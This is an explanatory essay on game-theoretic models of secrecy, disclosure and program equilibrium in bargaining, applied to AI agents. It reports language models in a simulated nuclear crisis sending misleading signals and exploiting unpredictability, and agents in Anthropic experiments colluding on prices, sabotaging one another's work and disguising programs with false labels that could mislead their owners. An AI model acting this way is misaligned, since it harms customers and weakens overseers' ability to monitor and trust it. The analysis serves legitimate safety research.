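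Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that q could also represent investment in military research that may fail, so neither government has to choose at random. The other side might know exactly how much a state had spent but not whether the research had worked.

This model supports the last step of the argument. When a state arms unpredictably, its rival is at first uncertain about what the state will do, but by the time they bargain, the state has private information about its own strength, as in Fearon's account.

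### What happens when they can show their arms

Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also considered states that can reveal their military capabilities perfectly, and found that this leads to peace. The example suggests that this is because armed states gain by proving their strength. Before paying for weapons, they average 52 if they can't prove it and 57 if they can, getting 64 from an unarmed opponent and 50 from an armed one. So they show their arms, and others assume that any state with nothing to show is unarmed. Both sides then know what a war would bring, and they settle.

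Peace leaves these states worse off, however. Once arms are visible, arming raises a state's payoff from 50 to 55 if the other side is unarmed, and from 36 to 41 if it is armed. Both states therefore arm, split the prize and keep 41 each, which is 2 less than they averaged when they armed in secret and sometimes fought. If they could choose the rules in advance, both would choose secrecy. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) describes a similar result in a model where two countries can see everything about each other. They build weapons because strength wins better terms, but they never fight.

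States that preferred secrecy beforehand would still have trouble keeping it, because each would want to reveal its weapons once it had armed. The wars in this model therefore depend on states being unable to prove their strength. An AI agent that others can simulate may be able to prove its strength easily.

Better but still imperfect modeling could make conflict more likely. Meirowitz and colleagues add peace talks in which the two sides tell each other whether they have armed. Suppose the talks let two armed states avoid war one time in ten by splitting the prize. Arming is then less dangerous, so the probability that a state arms rises to about 56 percent, and nearly 28 percent of disputes end in war, up from 25 percent without the talks. If states had armed only as often as before, the share would have fallen to 22.5 percent.

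Meirowitz and colleagues prove that, in their model, talks that make existing disputes safer increase arming and conflict overall whenever the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high. A mediator who controls what each side learns can do better. She sometimes keeps an armed state from finding out that its opponent is weak, so the armed state accepts a smaller settlement and has less to gain from arming. The paper leaves open whether inspections or spying, which is the closest of the methods it discusses to modeling an unwilling agent, would also increase arming and conflict.

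### Why a side may refuse to give free proof

Armies can sometimes prove their strength at little risk. Some 1,200 Union infantry originally defended the town of Munfordville. The Union commander, John Wilder, surrendered it after the Confederate general Simon Buckner let him count the guns of an army of about 24,000. Buckner risked little by showing the guns, because Wilder could hardly have used what he learned to defeat such a large army.

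Lindsey's model concerns information that the enemy could use. An attacker chooses between a direct plan, whose prospects both sides know, and an indirect one, whose prospects only the attacker knows. The defender has to prepare for one of them without knowing which is coming. Let p be the probability that a direct attack succeeds when the defender has prepared for the indirect one. If the defender prepares for the right attack, this multiplies the attacker's chance of success by α, which is less than 1. β is the quality of the indirect plan relative to the direct one.

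Lindsey distinguishes three types of attacker. A strong attacker has an indirect plan good enough to use even if the defender expects it (β = 1/α). A middle one has two equally good plans (β = 1), and a weak one has an indirect plan that is worse than a direct attack even when it surprises the defender (β = α). The table shows each type's chance of winning when p is 60 percent and α is two thirds.

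| Defender prepares for | Attacker uses | Formula | Strong | Middle | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct plan | αp | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Direct attack | Indirect plan | βp | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Indirect attack | Direct plan | p | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Indirect attack | Indirect plan | αβp | 60% | 40% | 27% |

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 if they go to war. The attacker can reveal its strength at no loss, and the defender will believe it. The two sides then equally split the 20 they save by avoiding war, so a strong attacker gets 60, a middle one 50 and a weak one 40.

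If the defender doesn't know the attacker's type and prepares for each plan half the time, a strong attacker using its indirect plan wins 75 percent of the time. War is then worth 65 to the attacker, 5 more than it would get by revealing its type. It therefore refuses to prove its type, even though doing so would use no resources and would prevent a war.

This works only if some weak attackers fight too. If only strong ones did, the defender would infer that any attacker was strong and prepare for the indirect plan, and war would then be worth only 50 to a strong attacker. A weak attacker gets 40 on average whether it fights or reveals its type, so it is willing to do either. When weak attackers outnumber strong ones three to two among those who fight, the defender does equally well with either preparation. A middle attacker expects only 40 from war, so it takes the 50.

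The defender could prevent these wars but may prefer to risk them. Suppose that out of 100 attackers, 4 are strong, 20 are middle and 76 are weak. All the strong attackers and 6 of the weak ones fight, which makes ten wars. If the defender opened with an offer slightly above 43, every weak attacker would accept it, and the strong ones, with nobody left to hide among, would reveal themselves. But the defender would also give about 3 more than necessary to the 70 weak attackers that would have settled for 40, so it does slightly better by risking the wars.

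Lindsey compares this with the 1991 Gulf War. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, which matched Iraqi commanders' expectations. They then planned a sweep through the desert to the west, which Iraq did not anticipate, and expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. The United States could have shown that its forces could navigate the desert, since most of their satellite navigation receivers were commercial models, but Iraq could then have moved its defences.

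Attackers can also gain when others overestimate them. In 1756, Britain feared a French invasion across the English Channel, although France had no troop transports in the Channel ports. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home, and France captured the weakly defended island of Minorca. In Lindsey's model, overestimating an opponent can cause a war because the defender prepares for the wrong attack, whereas in most bargaining models it leads only to larger concessions.

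These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but Lindsey chose them to illustrate the model, so they can't show how often it operates. Some wider evidence suggests that attackers often hide their plans. Barton Whaley studied 63 attempted surprise attacks from 1914 to 1968 and found that nearly three quarters involved surprise about the attack's place or direction.

### Looking weak and staying quiet

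A strong side may also hide its strength to catch an enemy unprepared. Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) analyses this using a state that can mobilize more troops if it learns its opponent is strong. China's secret movement of forces into Korea when it entered the war in late 1950 fits this pattern. The secrecy gave up any chance of deterring the American-led advance but allowed a surprise attack.

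Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60 percent of the time if its enemy has mobilized and 75 percent if it hasn't. War costs each side 10, and mobilizing costs the enemy another 10. A surprise attack is therefore worth 65 to the strong state. But if the strong state could prove its strength, the enemy would expect only 20 from mobilizing and fighting and would concede up to 80, so the strong state would do better to give the proof. Lindsey points out that war in Slantchev's model likewise depends on the strong side being unable to reveal its strength credibly and at no cost.

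Similar reasoning applies to intentions. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) considers threatened states that have options besides giving in or standing firm, such as mobilizing troops or draining the threatening state's resources. A determined state may then not say it is prepared to fight, even though saying so would prevent a war. In Trager's simulations, however, diplomatic statements made conflict less likely.

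Agents have the strongest reason to refuse free disclosure when the other side could use the information to prepare a better response. Simulation could make it hard for an AI agent to disclose only its strength, because a modeler who runs a copy to see how capable the agent is may also learn its plans.

### Unpredictable actions and uncertain strength

Lindsey's middle attacker shows that two sides can keep their plans secret and still avoid war. If the defender knows it faces this type, each side would choose between the two plans at random in a war, so neither could predict the other's choice. But both can calculate that the attacker would win half the time, so they settle at 50. Uncertainty about the result doesn't endanger bargaining unless one side knows something about the value of war that the other doesn't.

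If others know an agent's type and policy, it can hide which action it takes without restoring the uncertainty that leads to conflict. A guard who publishes the probability that she will be at each building, but hides where she is tonight, gives thieves no reason to misjudge how well she can defend the buildings. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a race between modeling other agents and resisting being modeled must bring back war.

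But if an agent randomizes over something that fixes its strength before bargaining starts, as the arming states do, the result becomes private information. Random behaviour can also hide an agent's type, as when a buyer looks first at his preferred item only half the time.

### When doubt prevents an attack

Opacity can prevent a war that openness would allow. Suppose a large state would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed small state but lose 40 by attacking one with powerful weapons. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that the small state is armed is below 20 percent. If a quarter of small states are armed and no small state admits inspectors, the large state attacks none of them. If inspectors could identify the unarmed three quarters, the large state would attack all of those.

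Baliga and Sjöström analysed this kind of ambiguity in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), where a small state can refuse inspections. Doubt about whether it has weapons can partly replace the weapons, so it may have less reason to acquire them. This protection fails if the large state's estimate falls below the threshold, or if it comes to fear what the small state might do later. Baliga and Sjöström also note in their 2013 review that building up arms can frighten other countries into attacking first.

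An alarming reputation can deter an attack or invite one, depending on the kind of conflict. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that a side that expects aggression has more reason to be aggressive itself if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. In other conditions, it has more reason to back off. An opaque agent that others suspect of planning an attack is safer when they respond by backing off. Fast cyberattacks might encourage aggression instead, if the losses are small and whoever strikes first gains a large advantage.

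Uncertainty can also deter war when neither side created it. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study's prediction that war is less likely when its outcome is more uncertain because other states might join. A state that is sure of victory has more reason to attack. But this uncertainty affects both sides, so neither has a secret to protect.

### When opacity costs more than it saves

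Hiding is not worthwhile if a war would be destructive enough. In the example based on Lindsey's model, a strong attacker fights because it gains more from surprise than the 10 it would lose from a war. If each side would lose more than 12, no attacker would fight, since the defender could not prepare in a way that made war worthwhile for strong and weak attackers at the same time. They would all reveal their types and settle. Weak attackers would still like to seem strong, but not enough to accept a war that destructive.

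Lindsey finds that war is most likely when the benefit of surprise is intermediate. The probability of war approaches zero when surprise makes almost no difference, because attackers gain little by hiding. It also approaches zero when surprise is overwhelmingly valuable, because the defender makes an offer generous enough to avoid the danger.

An agent may choose opacity when it shouldn't if it overestimates the benefit of surprise or underestimates how likely its opponent is to fight. Lindsey's attackers avoid these mistakes because they know their chances exactly and calculate without error. The rivals in Payne's simulated nuclear crises made mistakes of this sort, even though nuclear war would seem far too destructive to justify such gambles.

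### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In Payne's study, three language models played 21 games over 329 turns. They forecast each other's next moves on a scale where 450 is the first use of smaller nuclear weapons and 1,000, the maximum, is all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors measure how well each model predicted its rivals, not how hard that model was to predict, so they can't show whether erratic behavior protected a model.

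The forecasts could fail badly near a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On the last turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule then turned into all-out war. Gemini had seen only part of GPT-5.2's policy, because it had not yet observed how GPT-5.2 acted when time was running out.

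The models' public signals matched their actions about 70 percent of the time. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2, but only 50 percent for Gemini. Claude's low-level actions, taken when little was at stake, matched its signals 84 percent of the time. But 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its top-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals had a record of these mismatches but didn't adjust to them.

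Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns, Claude on 14 percent and GPT-5.2 on none. In one reply, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". It also planned to exploit an accidental escalation that had made it look more willing to take risks than it was. Against the other models, Gemini won four of its twelve games, while Claude won eight and GPT-5.2 won six. These results give no evidence that the tactic helped, though the models differed in many other ways.

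It is also unclear how far Gemini chose the tactic itself. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model playing that leader may have been following its role. In one game as that leader, Claude also referred to its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything to earn one.

Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, because a side that believes its rival's threats may escalate instead of backing down. The evidence comes from the games in which each model played a copy of itself.

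| Model playing itself | How credible the sides found each other | Turn on which nuclear escalation began | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

Of the three games, only Claude's fits the argument. The copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The copies of Gemini trusted each other least and reached the nuclear level soonest. With one game per model, the results can't separate the effect of credibility from each model's general willingness to escalate. They don't show that greater opacity would have made these crises safer.

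The deadlines are similarly hard to interpret because each belonged to a particular scenario, and the scenarios differed in other ways. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

The simulation is weak evidence about whether AI agents would choose opacity. The models could send misleading signals, but they couldn't publish their decision rules or spend resources simulating a rival, so they never had to choose between being readable and being opaque. The simulation also can't show whether uncertainty makes bargaining fail, because the models hardly bargained. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games.

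## Revealing some things and hiding others

An agent can reveal some things about itself and hide others. It might prove how strong it is while keeping its plans secret, or show its records to one reader but not another. If agents could do this reliably, they could settle disputes without revealing everything about themselves, and they would have less reason to become harder to model.

### Why silence can give an agent away

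Suppose four people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. Buyers know these values but can't tell which car is which. Each seller can get a free certificate that proves what her car is worth. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average, $2,500, for any of the cars.

The owner of the $4,000 car then gains $1,500 by showing her certificate. The three silent sellers now have cars worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car shows hers too. The average falls to $1,500, and the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Buyers now know that the only silent seller has the worst car.

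Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarizes the general result that, under a range of conditions, agents that can prove facts about themselves end up acting as if everyone knew everything. In the bargaining example based on Fearon's model, this could prevent war.

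### What stops the unraveling

Unraveling can stop partway if proof is expensive. If a certificate costs $600, the owners of the two best cars still buy one. A certificate would raise the price of the $2,000 car by only $500, so its owner doesn't buy one, and buyers pay $1,500 for either of the two worst cars.

Silence is also less damaging when some agents have nothing to show. Suppose there are eight sellers, two each with cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and one seller in each pair has lost the records needed for a certificate. The $3,000 and $4,000 sellers who still have their records show certificates. The other six stay silent, four because they have no records and two because they are hiding certificates for a $1,000 and a $2,000 car. These six cars are worth about $2,167 on average, so the owner of a $2,000 car gains by pretending to have lost her records.

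A seller can also run several tests and publish only the good results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender who announces one test publicly and may then run more in private. If the audience is very unsure how many more she could have run, and she would gain by being selective, being able to hide bad results leaves her worse off than if she could commit to running only the announced test.

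Unraveling also requires that the best type gain from being known. The owner of the $4,000 car does, but a strong A may not. If B makes the only offer and knows that A is strong, B offers 70, which is what A expects from war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents like this, whose counterpart would use full knowledge of them to leave them no better off than walking away would. It finds that such an agent can be worse off when it is able to disclose evidence than when it has none.

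The most serious obstacle is information that is valuable only while it stays secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of a country with a weak point, which can be adapted to A and B. As before, a weak A expects 50 from war and a strong A expects 70. B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is strong, so it offers 50. Now suppose A also has a poorly defended arms depot at one of two sites. If B destroyed the depot, B would gain 5 and A would lose 15, but if B attacked the wrong site, B would lose 8. While B has to guess the site, it would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it attacks neither.

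A can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also find the depot. If a strong A admits them, B offers 70 and then destroys the depot, which leaves A with 55. A expects 70 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. Lindsey's strong attackers decline to prove their strength, even when proof is free, for a similar reason.

A would not have this problem if it could show its army without showing the depot. In an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents may find it difficult to separate information in this way. If an agent can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts aren't clearly separated, it may also reveal information that others can exploit.

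The side receiving the information may also prefer to see less of it. B would do better to send inspectors who couldn't report the depot's location, since A might then admit them. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a related result. In simple signalling games where the receiver has only two possible actions, choosing in advance how much to see is as good for the receiver as committing to how it will respond.

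### Programs that read each other

If A can't hide the depot from the inspectors, B has to convince A that it won't attack. Programs that can read one another offer a way to make such promises.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers two programmers who must each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Suppose each gets 3 if they both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each programmer gets more by refusing, whether or not the other shares, yet both do better if they both share than if they both refuse.

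Now suppose each programmer submits a program to decide for him, and each program can read the other's text. One programmer submits a program that shares if the two texts are identical and refuses otherwise. If the other submits the same program, both get 3. If he submits anything else, the first program refuses and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing only his own program, so submitting this program is an equilibrium in which both share, even though they play only once.

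Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes in any finite game, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Some of these outcomes are bad. Two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In this setting, an agent has a strong incentive to be readable, since a program that hides its text gets the same treatment as a hostile one. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" because they rely on a test for identical text. If one programmer renames a variable, the programs won't share, even though they would otherwise behave identically.

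One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will reciprocate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such programs don't need identical code but can still be exploitable and sensitive to how the other program is written. Another alternative, from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), is a program that cooperates at once with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it.

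When two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one copy cooperates without running another simulation. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, as does every copy above that. Against a program that always refuses to cooperate, Oesterheld's program refuses 95 percent of the time. The refuser's average payoff is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

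This program supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's, and it doesn't generally work with three or more players. Cooper and colleagues extend the approach and show that it can support many more outcomes if the programs share a source of random numbers.

### Proof for those who have promised not to exploit it

DiGiovanni and Clifton use the same idea to control the release of private information. Suppose B submits a program that offers A 72 if A proves it is strong and 50 otherwise, and that never attacks the depot. A's program reads B's and admits the inspectors only if it finds these promises. The table shows what happens when A is strong.

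| What a strong A shows | What B does | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Offers 50, which leads to war | 70 | 10 |
| Strength and depot, with no promise from B | Offers 70 and destroys the depot | 55 | 35 |
| Strength and depot, after B has bound itself | Offers 72 and leaves the depot alone | 72 | 28 |

B would prefer the second row, but a strong A won't agree to it. By binding itself, B raises its average payoff across both types of A from 38 to 43.4. A strong A gains 2, and a weak A still gets 50. A weak A would prefer the payoff of 72, so the arrangement works only because B can check A's strength.

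In the general version, several agents can make their disclosures depend on one another. If they all submit suitable programs, they reveal their private information and carry out the agreed actions. If one submits a different program, the others share their information among themselves, keep it from that agent, and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach any efficient outcome this way, as long as each expects at least as much from that outcome as it would get while being punished.

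Each agent could end up waiting for the others to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this as Oesterheld did, by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. An agent that submits a different program can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1 percent, the agent gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

Conditional disclosure can also help when nobody has a weak point. In an example from the earlier version of their paper, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Suppose each firm privately values the prize at between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm that values the prize at 80 bids 32. It wins 80 percent of the time, so it gains 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32 on average.

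If both firms instead commit to revealing their values, and the firm with the lower value bids nothing, the other can win with a tiny bid. The firm that values the prize at 80 then gains almost 64 on average. The firms must be able to prove their values, because otherwise each would claim to have the higher one.

### What each side has to verify

Unraveling requires proof that nobody can fake, and the audience has to know that a silent agent could have provided it. When agents can only make claims, others may still catch a lie by comparing what different agents say. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a language model chose routes using reports from four simulated scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still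 made about 85 percent of its decisions correctly, compared with about 62 percent for the weakest models.

Program equilibrium requires each agent to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. In Tennenholtz's model, both programs run on a shared computer that gives each the other's text. Two firms with their own servers would need another way to verify what the other is running. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

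Conditional disclosure also requires the promise to hold after the secret is out. Once B knows where the depot is, it gains 5 by attacking, so A needs to know that B can't change its program. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that companies face the same problem when they share ideas. A patent requires them to publish an invention, which helps competitors design around it. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement takes costly monitoring and lawsuits.

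A's code may also contain the secret, in which case B learns it by checking A's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for decisions separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure computing environment where the copies can read each other completely but can report only what the agents have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the system deletes everything inside.

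DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions could yet meet these requirements. A neural network's commitments may be hard to find in its parameters, so agents from different developers might be unable to verify each other's unless the developers cooperate.

The power to make binding promises also has dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among them. It therefore proposes research on limiting agents' power to commit, and on mutual simulation and transparency.

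### Language models that read each other's code

Language models must be able to read programs well to use these methods. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

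OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, since either might have given the strategy away. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 percent of the time. The models made significantly more mistakes on programs that used random numbers.

Errors at this rate don't necessarily prevent cooperation. Suppose two agents in the disk-space game each share only with a program they judge to be cooperative, and each judgment is independently wrong 12 percent of the time. Each then averages a payoff of about 2.9. An agent that always refuses gets 5 when it is misjudged as cooperative and 1 otherwise, or about 1.5 on average. But the test covered only how programs treat an opponent that always cooperates, so a program could pass it while exploiting other opponents.

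In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each agent saw the other's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other as they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their payoffs, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive when it helped. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid.

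The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Every type of agent did best against cooperative agents, but took only moderate advantage of them. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents turned to strategies based on earlier play.

The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their payoffs took over the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Readable code therefore did not by itself eliminate deception, though these results come from one model and two games.

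The agents in this experiment could read each other's programs but not the models that wrote them. A model could submit a cooperative program in one round and a hostile one in the next. Agents may be able to cooperate with less information than a full program provides. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

### Openness to owners and openness to rivals

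An agent's disclosures matter to its developers and users as well as to the other side. Developers need to find the agent's faults, and users need to know what it is doing for them. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on "privacy-preserving monitoring", which would let someone check an agent without learning all its secrets.

Suppose a company's agent negotiates contracts and keeps a plain-language record of its reasoning, including the highest price it would pay. The company reads the record and catches mistakes that would otherwise cost it an average of 10 per contract. If the other side obtains the record, the company loses 30. The record is worth keeping as long as the chance of a leak is below one third.

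But the company may give up the record at a lower risk of a leak if the mistakes mostly hurt other people. If 6 of the 10 would fall on its customers, the company saves only 4 by keeping the record, so it will prefer an agent without one once the chance of a leak exceeds 4/30, or about 13 percent. Between 13 and 33 percent, the company gains from an unreadable agent, but its customers lose more than it gains.

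If rivals got better at stealing or reconstructing such records, more companies would cross this threshold. A company can protect the record instead of abolishing it. If better security cuts the chance of a leak from 20 percent to 5 percent, the company will keep the record as long as the security costs less than 2.5 per contract.

An agent can also give different readers different information. The guard who protects the vault and the shop can tell her employer which one she will guard tonight, while thieves know only the odds for each. Kovařík and colleagues showed with the password example that this kind of privacy can help both sides.

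A third party could also control what each side learns. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that platforms where AI agents interact should sometimes act as mediators, for instance by choosing what information to give each agent's designer. They acknowledge that badly designed mediation can do more harm than good. DiGiovanni and Clifton's method needs no trusted mediator, but it needs much stronger verification.

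Openness between agents can also harm outsiders. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices. Customers would have been better off if the sellers had been less able to predict one another.

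### Hard to read or unwilling to be read

An agent with no reason to hide anything can still be hard to understand, because its reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow or it may fail to mention something important. Anthropic tested for the second problem by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time.

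These agents shared a goal and gained nothing by keeping quiet. In the same report, Anthropic describes agents that did have a reason to hide. It asked three copies of a model to translate the same program into different programming languages, without telling them about one another. The agents interfered with each other's work, and some disguised their own programs as a rival's or gave them harmless-looking names.

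Some of these agents wrote down their plans in plain language, so Anthropic's researchers could read their reasoning even though the agents were trying to hide their work from rivals. But an engineer who looked only at the programs would have seen the same false labels as the other agents. Concealment aimed at rivals can therefore mislead an agent's owners even if the agent has no motive to deceive them.

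Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, although in some they locked the others out first. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene. The experiment doesn't show whether these explanations caused the truces, since the more cooperative agents may also have been more willing to explain.

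Better tools for analysing a model, or training it to explain itself more clearly, may help when its reasoning is unreadable. When an agent has a motive to hide its reasoning, the developer also has to change what the agent stands to lose by being understood. For example, the three translating agents had less reason to disguise their work once they could ask a person to settle the conflict.
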